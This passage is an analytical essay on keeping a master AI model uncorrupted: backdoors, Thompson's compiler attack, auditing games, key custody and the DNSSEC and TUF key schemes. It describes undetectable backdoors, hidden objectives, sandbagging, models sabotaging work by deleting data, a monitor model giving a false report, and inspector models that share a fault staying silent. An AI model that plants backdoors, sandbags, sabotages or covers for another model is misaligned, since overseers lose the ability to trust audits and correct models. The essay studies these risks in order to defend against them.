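| Case | Error or capture | Time to discovery | Known or possible reach | Signed or approved as usual? | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Capture | 9 days, but 7 weeks for the Google certificate | At least 531 false certificates, about 300,000 internet addresses | Yes | DigiNotar, then a user for the certificate it missed |
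| SolarWinds, 2020 | Capture | About 9 months | Up to 18,000 customers exposed, fewer than 100 hacked | Yes | A security firm among the victims |
| Microsoft key, 2023 | Capture | At least a month | 22 organisations, 503 personal accounts | Yes | A customer |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Capture | 34 days | Mostly test editions of Linux | Yes | An engineer outside the project |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Error | Minutes, after 5 months as a latent fault | 8.5 million machines | Yes | Customers and the company, almost together |
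| Rotarix, 2010 | Error | More than 5 years of use | Tens of millions of doses | Yes | An academic laboratory |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Error | 2 to 3 days | Up to 500 million weekly users | Yes | Users and OpenAI |
| Grok's instructions, 2025 | Capture | Hours | Replies by Grok's account on X | No | Users |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Error, by xAI's account | A day or two | Some answers on contested subjects | Yes | Users |

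In eight of the nine cases, the bad product had the signature or approval people normally relied on, and this did not stop it. That is partly true by definition, because a signature only records approval. The list also leaves out the many times a signature check rejected a file that someone had altered on the way to the user. In the ninth case, whoever changed Grok's instructions bypassed the authority. A machine that refused unsigned instructions might have stopped them, but it would have accepted Jia Tan's signed releases.

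Narrower permissions would have helped more than stronger signatures. Chrome rejected the false Google certificate because it accepted only certain signers for Google's sites, even when the signature was valid. If Microsoft's mail system had enforced its own rule that consumer keys open only consumer accounts, the stolen key could not have opened accounts at the 22 organisations. Signatures also helped with the repairs, because once an authority withdraws a key or certificate, every machine that checks can refuse anything signed with it.

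Outsiders found the problem first in six of the cases in the table. In two others, CrowdStrike and GPT-4o, the company and its customers noticed at roughly the same time. Only DigiNotar found its problem before outsiders did, and it missed the certificate that did the most harm. Outsiders seem to have done better because there were far more of them and because they compared the product with something the source had not supplied. Freund knew how long a login should take, the State Department had its own rule about normal access to its mail, and the San Francisco team read whatever DNA was in the vial. DigiNotar's successful check also compared the certificates with separate records. An authority can make such comparisons itself if it keeps independent records and its checks are working.

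DigiNotar and OpenAI also had warnings that they did not fully act on. DigiNotar's staff knew about the break-in for almost six weeks before the Gmail user's complaint, but the people in charge thought the problem was solved. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong before the release, and its leaders decided that the concern was too vague to justify a delay.

How long a fault stayed hidden depended more on whether it had visible effects than on whether it was an error or a capture. The error in Rotarix lasted longest because it caused no known illness, whereas the capture of Grok's instructions failed within hours because the results were absurd. The four captures that people tried to hide took between nine days and about nine months to discover. Four well-known cases are far too few to support a forecast for AI.

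The way such cases become known also distorts the comparison. When an authority finds a fault before release and quietly corrects it, there is usually no inquiry or news report. If an authority catches 99 faults out of 100 this way and a customer finds the last one, the public record will contain only the one the customer found. The six cases out of nine therefore show that when a fault gets past the authority and becomes public, someone else often finds it, but not that outsiders find most faults.

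The table includes only failures that someone has noticed, so it over-represents faults that were conspicuous, clumsy or unlucky. A capture that began ten years ago and still works undetected would not appear in it. The SolarWinds attack stayed hidden for nine months, but a careful captor could stay hidden for longer.

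## Could inspection show that the master is corrupt?

Inspection can show that a master file has not changed since the authority signed it, but no existing method can prove that the file was sound when it was signed. In the first check, which is routine, a program computes a hash, a short string that depends on every digit in the file, and compares it with the hash from the time of signing. The bad SolarWinds update would have passed this check because the intruders had added their backdoor before the company signed the file.

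Inspectors can look for a fault that predates the signature by studying how the developers made the master, analysing its weights or testing its behaviour. All three approaches have exposed planted faults in experiments, but a careful attacker may be able to evade any of them.

### Clean source code and a corrupt compiler

Inspectors can read every instruction for making a program and still miss a fault in the tool that carries out the instructions. Thompson explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example was a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into an executable, the machine code that a computer runs. The compiler for the language C is itself written in C, so programmers need an existing compiler to produce each new one.

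Thompson's first example was harmless. Programmers wanted C to accept "\v" as a code for the vertical tab, character number 11. The existing compiler did not recognise the code, so they wrote the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiled it and installed the result. They could then replace the 11 in the source with "\v", because the installed compiler already translated "\v" into 11. This part of the source no longer contained the number, but every later compiler inherited it from the one before.

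Thompson then used the same trick maliciously. He added two instructions to the compiler's source. The first made the compiler insert an extra password, known to him, whenever it translated the login program of the UNIX operating system. The second made it insert both instructions whenever it translated the compiler. He could compile this version once, install it and delete both instructions from the source. Anyone who then read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, yet every new compiler would contain both instructions and pass them on. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Compilers have also been attacked outside the laboratory. In 2009 a virus called Induc infected copies of the compiler for the language Delphi, which then put the virus into the programs they compiled.

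In a germline design, the training code and data correspond to the source code, and the instances that help build the successor to the compiler. Reviewers could approve every line of the training code and still miss a trait that those instances pass on through innocent-looking text. The comparison overstates the danger in one respect, because Thompson's instructions copied themselves exactly every time, while the agents in Zhou and Sehwag's experiment failed in most attempts to pass a trait to a successor.

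### Checking one compiler with another

For two decades, programmers had no good defence against Thompson's attack. David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* describes one that he published in 2005 and extended in 2009. Let A be the suspect compiler and *s* the source code that supposedly produced it. In the simplest case, A's makers claim that A compiled itself. Wheeler's test needs a second compiler, T, that other people made independently.

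1. Compile *s* with T. The result, B, will not look like A, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But if T works correctly, B will behave as *s* describes.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, digit by digit.

If A is honest, A and B are two translations of the same program, so they produce the same output from the same input. A came from running that program on *s*, and so did C, which means that C and A must be identical. If A contains Thompson's instructions, which are not in *s*, then B and C will lack them and the comparison will fail. Writing *c*(*s*, X) for what compiler X produces from *s*, the test is whether

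*c*(*s*, *c*(*s*, T)) = A

The test works only if the compiler is deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. Most compilers are, or can be with the right settings. A mismatch can still have an innocent cause, such as an incomplete record of the settings A's makers used. Testers should therefore first check that A can reproduce itself from *s*. Passing this check doesn't show that A is clean, because a corrupt compiler can reproduce itself too.

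The second compiler, T, does not have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it has no fault that affects this test. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defenders can choose T after the attack. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that he had corrupted on purpose, and the test detected the corruption.

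Passing the test shows that a compiler's executable matches its source. The compiler could still be malicious, but people can look for malicious instructions by reading the source. Wheeler also explains that using T for everything and discarding A would not be enough, because everyone would then depend completely on T, with nothing to check it against.

### Why the method doesn't carry over to trained models

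Developers could record the data, settings and random numbers they used in training and ask someone else to repeat the run. If the second run produced the same weights, nobody could have swapped the file after the first. Repeating the run would cost as much as the original training, and an exact match would be difficult to get. Computers round their results, so the sum of a long list of numbers can depend slightly on the order in which the chips add them. These differences can grow over a long run, so two honest runs may end with different weights unless the developers control the order of every calculation.

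Even if repeating the training run produced an exact match, the master could still be corrupt, just as a compiler that reproduces itself can still contain a fault. If the present master wrote some of the training text, repeating the run with the same text would reproduce any fault in it. An equivalent of Wheeler's test would need another model, of independent origin, to write the master's part of the text again.

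The analogy with compilers fails at the second step of the test. Two correct compilers can produce executables that look different but do exactly the same thing, so the differences disappear in that step. Two sound models would write different training text, and successors trained on those texts would behave differently, so a mismatch would not be evidence of corruption. Inspectors could instead compare how the two successors behave, which might expose a large difference in character. This comparison would probably miss a backdoor, because the two models would behave alike until someone used the trigger.

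A match would also be less useful than it is for compilers. A programmer can work out what a program will do by reading its source code, but the experiments with owls and the United Kingdom showed that nobody can do this with training data. Proving that the weights came from the stated data would therefore not prove that the data was safe.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Inspectors who can't verify how the developers made a model may be unable to find a backdoor by examining the finished model, however closely they look. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models, finding a backdoor this way is impossible in practice, given certain standard assumptions in cryptography.

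Their results concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key to it. With the key, the company can get any loan application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. The model still does well when the bank tests its accuracy, because ordinary applications almost never contain the combination of details that triggers the backdoor.

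Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They prove two main results, for inspectors with different kinds of access to the model.

The first result applies to inspectors who can submit inputs and see the answers but can't look inside the model. An attacker can add a part to any classifier that checks whether some of the input's least significant digits form a valid digital signature for the rest. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it answers as before. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The result assumes that signatures can't be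 forged, as does any germline design that relies on signing keys. Seeing some of the attacker's altered inputs wouldn't help anyone make new ones. An inspector who could read the weights might still find the added part.

The second result holds even if inspectors have the complete model and all its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two simple kinds of model, including a neural network with a single hidden layer. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. Without the key, nobody can tell these numbers from truly random ones in a reasonable time. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, including one about grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Many cryptographers rely on such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

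It is still unknown whether the second result holds for large language models, which have many layers and are trained differently. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. It shows only that some backdoors can be undetectable, and a real attacker might plant a cruder one. They think backdoors planted by poisoning the data are likely to leave traces that statistical methods can find. A secret loyalty might be easier to detect than the backdoor in the proof, because it has to affect the model's behaviour in many situations instead of responding to one secret key.

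The theorem does not rule out defences that work without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three:

- **Verified training.** The trainer supplies a mathematical proof of having carried out an agreed procedure correctly, which an inspector can check quickly. The inspector also has to control the random numbers, or several servers have to generate them together, at least one of them honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.
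- **Further training.** The buyer trains the model a little more, hoping to disrupt the backdoor. The backdoors based on signatures can survive this.
- **Random noise.** The buyer slightly alters each input at random before the model sees it, which can spoil the attacker's own alterations. The buyer has to know roughly how large those are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can make larger ones.

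Verified training would suit a minting authority best, because the authority can set the training procedure itself. But a proof that the trainer followed the procedure would still be valid if the agreed training data were poisoned.

### What auditors find in practice

The theorem describes what an ideal attacker could do to simple models. Researchers test how well inspection works on language models by running auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

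Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and keep it secret, then asked four teams to investigate. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The minting authority would normally have the same access as the first three teams, while customers who use the model over the internet usually have only the access of the fourth.

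Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes giving the same task to AI agents. One agent alone uncovered the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to stick to an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Searching the training data and analysing the model's internal activity were both essential. Anthropic had also used this task to develop the agents, so these rates may be too high.

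A single game can't show how much the result depends on the particular fault. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to confess. They had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The table gives some of the results.

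| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of tests by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A second AI model that wrote many varied texts for the suspect model to continue | 58.0% |

Some tools made the agent less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent might ignore useful evidence, confuse it with noise or fail to draw a conclusion from it. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent found more than 80 per cent of the behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. The tool helped much less when models had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models had also gone through the stronger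 form of training against confession. An attacker would presumably choose the method that is hardest to detect.

Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. False alarms were a serious problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A model sandbags when it hides an ability by performing badly on purpose. The auditors received five models. Two were sandbagging, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models.

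The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they classified two of the five correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. But training on a single correct answer made both sandbaggers perform at their full ability. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at showing which models had it. An authority that only wants a sound master might accept that. The researchers had trained these sandbaggers to underperform unless they saw a password, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models which hide their abilities for reasons of their own may be harder to fix.

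Inspection works much better when nobody tries to hide the fault. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. Three of the five models in the test sabotaged work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but had not been trained to conceal it. One human auditor, working with an AI agent, identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged individual incriminating conversations from the other two, but lost this evidence when it summarised about 2,100 conversations.

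These results suggest that an audit can catch a conspicuous error fairly reliably, but a skilled captor much less so. How much a clean audit should reassure an authority also depends on how common faults are. Suppose that 1 master in 1,000 is faulty, and that an audit catches 58 per cent of faulty masters and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones (the second rate is only illustrative). A master that passes then has about a 1 in 2,100 chance of being faulty, and one that is flagged still has only about a 1 in 170 chance. After many false alarms, operators might well dismiss a real one, much as the leaders at OpenAI overruled their uneasy testers.

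### Scanning for backdoors

An auditor who converses with a model is unlikely to hit on a secret trigger by chance. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that tries to work out the trigger from the weights. It relies on three signs that Microsoft's researchers found in backdoored language models:

- The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text, and its answer becomes far more predictable than usual.
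- The model has memorised parts of the poisoned data, and will reproduce them when it receives only the special markers that normally frame a conversation.
- Part of the trigger, or a slightly wrong version of it, often sets off the backdoor too.

The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text. It then picks out suspicious phrases, scores them for these signs and lists the likeliest triggers. It works without prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, much smaller than today's leading ones. In its announcement, the company describes the false alarm rate as low but gives no figure for it or for the share of backdoors the scanner misses.

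The scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same response. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when the response varies, such as when the model writes insecure code. It would therefore have difficulty with the backdoored coding model in Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical case. The trigger in that case would add to the difficulty, because it was a set of clues about who would use the software instead of a fixed phrase.

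A later experiment supports this doubt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor that responded to people who seemed obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt to see whether the poisoned data would surface. Only one text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The researchers' own method ranked this text second for suspiciousness, behind a meaningless number. They tested only the idea that backdoored models leak their triggers, not Microsoft's complete scanner.

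The training data may be the best place to look for secret loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, audits that relied only on conversation caught few of the loyal models, while checks of the training data did better.

### Inspectors from the same master

Much of this inspection already depends on AI. Treutlein and colleagues report that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones. If the inspectors are instances of the master they inspect, or of the master that helped build it, they may share its fault. An inspector with a secret loyalty might recognise the same loyalty in another model and not report it, while an honest inspector might fail to notice a fault it shares.

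Adding more inspectors of the same kind doesn't solve this. Let *b* be the chance that a fault in the master also prevents every inspector minted from it from reporting the fault. Otherwise, each inspector has a chance *d* of catching it, independently of the others. The chance that *n* inspectors all miss the fault is

*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)^*n*

which never falls below *b*. If *b* is 20 per cent and *d* is 50 per cent, ten inspectors miss the fault 20.1 per cent of the time, and a thousand do hardly any better. Three inspectors of separate origin, each with the same 50 per cent chance of catching the fault and no shared blind spot, would all miss it only 12.5 per cent of the time.

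Wheeler's second compiler has the same advantage. It need not be better than the suspect one to be useful, because an attacker would have to corrupt it separately. The authority could likewise use inspectors from another developer, or a master that predates the suspected fault, and choose them only after the new master is complete, so that an attacker would not know which inspectors to prepare for.

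Separate origin protects better against capture than against error. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that people had written independently to do the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain, perhaps because some parts of the job were hard for everyone. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may well make the same mistakes. They are much less likely to share a secret loyalty, unless someone planted it in text they all learned from.

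The published audits don't show how large *b* is, because none of them planted in the inspector the fault it was looking for. In AuditBench, for example, a Claude model investigated models built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The saboteur audit contains one hint that a model can fail as an inspector even without a planted fault. In one test conversation, one of the two harmless models was assigned to monitor another AI system and gave a clearly false and misleading report.

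Human inspectors are not copies of any master, but they rely on AI to choose what they read. In the saboteur audit, the agent's summary missed two saboteurs. The human auditor caught them by reading the conversations that an AI system had scored highest for worrying behaviour. If that system had shared the saboteurs' aims and scored those conversations low, the auditor would probably not have reached them in two hours.

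## Who holds the keys and the master weights, and how is a bad master replaced?

An AI company normally trains its models, decides which to release and stores the weights itself, so one intruder or one leader may be able to control everything a germline design depends on. The usual remedy is to divide the work among people who don't answer to one another, and to split the signing key so that nobody can use it alone. This protects well against theft but much less against leaders who can lawfully give the key holders orders, and it doesn't stop honest holders from signing a bad master. Replacing a bad master requires a sound earlier version and the power to impose it. The operators of the internet's address system have twice replaced the key it relies on, and even those planned changes took years.

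### Four jobs to keep apart

A candidate for the master has to be trained, approved, signed and stored, and giving each job to a separate team lets the teams limit one another. Trainers can hide a fault in a candidate, but the approvers may find it. Approvers can choose the worst candidate on offer, but they can't slip in one of their own. Signers compute the file's hash and sign only if it matches the hash the approvers recorded, without judging the file's quality. Storekeepers can lose or leak the file, but without the key they can't pass off another file as the master.

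Combining two of the jobs removes a check. If the trainers also approve the candidate, nobody else has to look at it. If the storekeepers also hold the signing key, they can replace the master and sign the replacement. Even when the jobs are separate, the approvers' check is weak because much of what they know about a candidate comes from the people who trained it.

The key and the weights also need different storage. A signing key takes up less space than a page of text and can stay in a safe nearly all the time. The weights of a large model may fill a terabyte, and every machine that runs an instance needs them, so a thief has many more chances to copy the weights than the key. Signatures don't prevent this theft, since the thief can run the stolen weights on machines that don't check signatures, but they make it hard to feed altered weights back into the authorised population.

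### Splitting a signing key

In threshold custody, several people each hold a share of a key, and a set number of them must act together to use the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). It relies on the fact that two points determine a line, three a parabola, and so on.

Suppose that the secret is 42 and any two holders should be able to recover it. Whoever divides the secret picks a random slope, say 7, and draws the line *y* = 42 + 7*x*. The first three holders get the points at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, where *y* is 49, 56 and 63. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off its height at *x* = 0, which is 42. A single holder learns nothing about the secret, because a line can be drawn through their point to any possible secret. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around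 at twelve, so that every secret remains equally likely to someone with only one point.

To require *k* holders, the divider uses a curve with *k* − 1 random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*^(*k*−1)

where *s* is the secret and each holder receives the value of *f* at a different *x*. Any *k* values fix the curve and therefore *s*, while *k* − 1 values are compatible with every possible *s*.

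For a key that needs five of seven holders, suppose that a thief has a 5 per cent chance of obtaining each share, independently of the others. There are 21 ways to choose five holders from seven, 7 ways to choose six and 1 way to choose all of them, so the chance of theft is

21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. The authority can also lose the use of its own key. If each holder has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable, because of death, illness or a lost card, the chance that three or more are unavailable at once is about 0.4 per cent. The table shows how the choice of threshold trades one risk against the other.

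| Holders needed | Chance of theft | Chance that the key is unusable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.4% | 6 in a million |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 6 in a million | 0.4% |
| 7 of 7 | less than 1 in a billion | 30% |

These figures depend heavily on the risks to each holder's share being independent. If all seven holders keep their shares on the same model of card, and there is a 5 per cent chance that a thief knows how to read that card, the chance of theft goes back to about 5 per cent. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that one attack exposes every share makes theft more than 160 times as likely as it would be if the risks were independent. Giving the holders different equipment, employers and countries is therefore more useful than adding an eighth holder.

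Shamir's method is also vulnerable when the holders combine their shares to rebuild the key, because whoever controls the computer they use can copy it. To guard against this, they can use a tamper-resistant device to rebuild the key, or a threshold signature scheme, in which each holder computes part of the signature and nobody ever assembles the key.

None of this protects against a bad master that the holders believe to be good. Seven honest people who rely on the same test report will probably all sign or all refuse. Adding holders makes unauthorised use of the key less likely, but it improves decisions about whether to sign only if some of the holders have their own evidence about the file.

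### The internet's root key

The best-documented example of threshold custody protects the Domain Name System, which turns names like example.org into the numerical addresses computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to prevent forged answers. The signatures form a chain that starts from one key for the root zone, the top level of the system. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, must already have the public half of this key to check the other signatures. A key that must be trusted in advance like this is called a root of trust.

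ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, is responsible for the root key through its IANA functions. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out the rules. The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites in the United States. Activating a device requires three of seven officers to be present with their credentials. They must come from separate organisations, and none may be affiliated with ICANN, with its subsidiary that operates the key, or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The credentials stay in safe deposit boxes at the site and the officers keep only the box keys, so stealing three officers' keys would not be enough to activate a device. IANA sets the PIN on every card to 11223344 and relies mainly on safes, sealed bags and witnesses for security.

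Seven other people hold shares for use after a disaster. Five of them can combine their shares to recover a key that decrypts the backups of the root key. The backups stay at the guarded sites, so five stolen shares would not be enough either. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each holder must prove every year that they still have their share and travel to a site every five years to test or update their card. The lower threshold for daily use and the higher one for disasters fit the table above, since routine work can't stop whenever a few people are ill, and rebuilding the key is rare enough to justify assembling five.

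About four times a year, officers and staff meet for a ceremony to sign the keys that Verisign will use during the next quarter. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign prepares the list of keys a month or two in advance and sends it to IANA. One organisation therefore prepares the list and another signs it. External auditors and occasional guests watch the signing. The policy also limits what someone could do by misusing the root key. The key may sign only the root zone's own set of keys, and except in emergencies, no signature may be valid for more than 21 days.

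In 2020 the pandemic simultaneously prevented officers in many countries from travelling, which would have seemed almost impossible under the 0.4 per cent calculation. This failure of independence affected availability and did not involve theft. That April, IANA changed its policy so that the operators could prepare signatures further ahead in an emergency and hold them until needed.

### Replacing the root key in 2018 and 2026

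ICANN put the first root key into use in 2010 and has replaced it twice. Both replacements were planned and made while the old key was still secure, so they were easier than replacing a stolen key would be.

ICANN scheduled the first change for October 2017. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) explains that it postponed the change for a year because of confusing signals about whether resolvers were ready. ICANN could not inspect other people's resolvers, and any resolver without the new key would reject correct answers. The change took place on 11 October 2018 with minimal disruption. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reports that nothing came near the threshold the internet community had agreed for reversing the change.

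The second change took longer to begin because of ordinary obstacles, according to a timeline in ICANN's slides for NOG.FI, the Finnish network operators' group. Work towards a change in 2021 stopped because the key holders couldn't travel. ICANN made a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because support for the devices that held it was ending. It made another in April 2024 and published it in the root zone on 11 January 2025, 21 months before using it.

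Most resolvers can automatically accept a new root key signed by the old one after observing the new key for at least 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that someone who planted a false key would need to stay in control for over a month before resolvers trusted it. The delay gives people time to notice, but the method assumes that the old key is still trustworthy. A thief who has the old key can introduce a successor by the same procedure as the rightful owner, and a resolver can't tell the thief from the owner.

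The new key began signing the root zone on 11 October 2026. By July, ICANN had found that more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report whether they have accepted the new key had done so. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the registry for Japanese internet names, summarises ICANN's statement of 15 October. ICANN said in that statement that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

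Niiranen (2026) describes one of the failures in *ASUS missed the key*. His year-old ASUS router had the manufacturer's latest software, released on 31 August 2026, but it recognised only the old root key. Reddit's main page loaded but its images did not, because they came from addresses whose signatures the router now rejected. The internet company Cloudflare had added the new key to its software more than two years earlier. In Germany, Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports a mail administrator's complaint that servers with an older operating system had stopped delivering messages.

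These were small failures in a very large system, and the change succeeded, but it was made under favorable conditions. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the deletion of the old private key for April 2027, three years after the staff made its replacement. If the operators of a germline design discovered that a thief had their key, they would have days to replace it while an enemy used it against them.

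A neglected machine could also be harder to notice in a germline design. When a resolver misses a key change, websites fail to load and someone complains. An AI machine that missed the change would reject the new master and might keep running the bad one with no apparent problem. The operators could avoid this by giving each instance a short-lived permit, so that a machine nobody had updated would stop running.

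### Surviving a stolen key

Software engineers designed The Update Framework (TUF) on the assumption that thieves will sometimes get a key. It grew out of work that Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues described in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010). TUF gives different keys different powers and keeps the most powerful ones offline.

| Key | What it signs | What a thief could do with it alone |
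|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that machines should trust for each job | Replace every other key, if the thief has enough root keys to meet the threshold |
| Targets | The hashes of approved files | Approve a bad file, but not get machines to install it |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current lists | Very little without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest | Hide new updates from machines |

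Before installing a file, a machine checks the whole set of signatures. The timestamp must be recent and point to the right snapshot, the snapshot must name the current list of targets, and that list must contain the file's hash. An attacker who steals only the timestamp key, which has to be on a server because it is used often, can delay updates but can't deliver false ones. By contrast, the key stolen from Microsoft gave access to accounts it should not have worked for.

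The holders of the root keys can replace any of the other keys. Suppose there are five root keys and any three can sign a new root list. If a thief copies two, the holders can sign a list that leaves those two out. A machine accepts the new list only if it has enough signatures under both the old list's rules and the new list's, and a machine that has been off for a year works through each intermediate list in order. If the thief copies three keys, they can make a valid list too. TUF can't resolve the conflict between the two lists, so the operators have to send a new root to every machine by some other route.

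In a germline design, a few independent holders could keep the root keys and the minting authority could keep the targets key. The server that automatically issues permits would then need only a low-privilege key. Someone who broke into that server could mint too many copies of the real master, which might be dangerous, but could not mint anything else. But TUF would not have prevented the SolarWinds attack, because the company approved the corrupted file.

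TUF also hinders recovery unless the operators plan ahead. Machines refuse any list with a lower version number than the last one they accepted, to stop attackers from reinstalling old software with known weaknesses. To return to an older, sound master, an authority must therefore sign it again on a list with a higher number, which it can do only if it still controls the keys.

### What AI companies have promised

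AI companies have published more about keeping weights secret than about keeping them unaltered. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) sets out five security levels. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the most capable states when they make the theft a priority. Banerjee and Aarne observe that nobody has produced an equivalent for tampering. They want the US standards agency, NIST, to write voluntary guidance, and intelligence agencies to test companies' defences by attacking them. They also recommend logs that nobody can alter, strict access controls and programmes to detect disloyal insiders. They doubt that market pressure alone will get companies to pay for these measures.

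Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025 and began requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. It did not claim that the standard would stop states that specifically target the company, or the most sophisticated insiders. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, a developer must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders. Two-person access is a simple form of threshold custody, but it helps against tampering only if the rule covers changing the master as well as reading it.

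In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that month that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI, which no court can enforce. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

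Outside evaluators and auditors could supply the independent evidence that a quorum of key holders lacks. But if they can only inspect and report, they have to persuade the company's leaders, the government or the public to act on a bad master. A share of the signing key would let them refuse to sign it. The scrutiny that the companies announced in September does not include shared control of a key.

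Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, distinguishes three levels of protection that a company might have against tampering.

| Level | Audits the finished model | Prevents anyone from swapping the model in use | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Under Plan C, an attacker can swap the model after the audit without having to fool the auditors. In a note he calls rough, Davidson suspects that the leading companies are at this level now, though their own security staff may know better. Signature checks on every machine would achieve much of Plan B. Plan A is harder, because poisoned data can arrive at any stage of training and the record must cover everything.

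Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could cause a catastrophe, because AI capable enough to make that possible could also speed up the necessary engineering. This may be too hopeful for a germline design, because if the current master is already corrupt and its instances build the record-keeping system, the company can't rely on the record to expose the corruption.

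### Leaders with lawful authority

The calculations for split keys assume that an attacker has to steal them. A chief executive doesn't need to steal anything if the key holders are employees who normally do what the chief executive asks. Suppose each of seven employees would sign on request nine times out of ten. The chance of getting the five signatures needed is then 97 per cent. If the seven work for other organisations and each would agree only three times in ten, the chance is about 3 per cent. The threshold is the same in both cases, so the protection comes almost entirely from who holds the keys.

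Even if some employees refuse, a leader could replace them, change the approval threshold or move the decision to another committee. Each step can be lawful and have an ordinary business reason, so monitoring systems that look for people exceeding their authority may not detect it. Forethought expects that leaders could also demand exclusive access to the most capable systems, citing security or productivity, which would leave fewer colleagues able to notice misuse.

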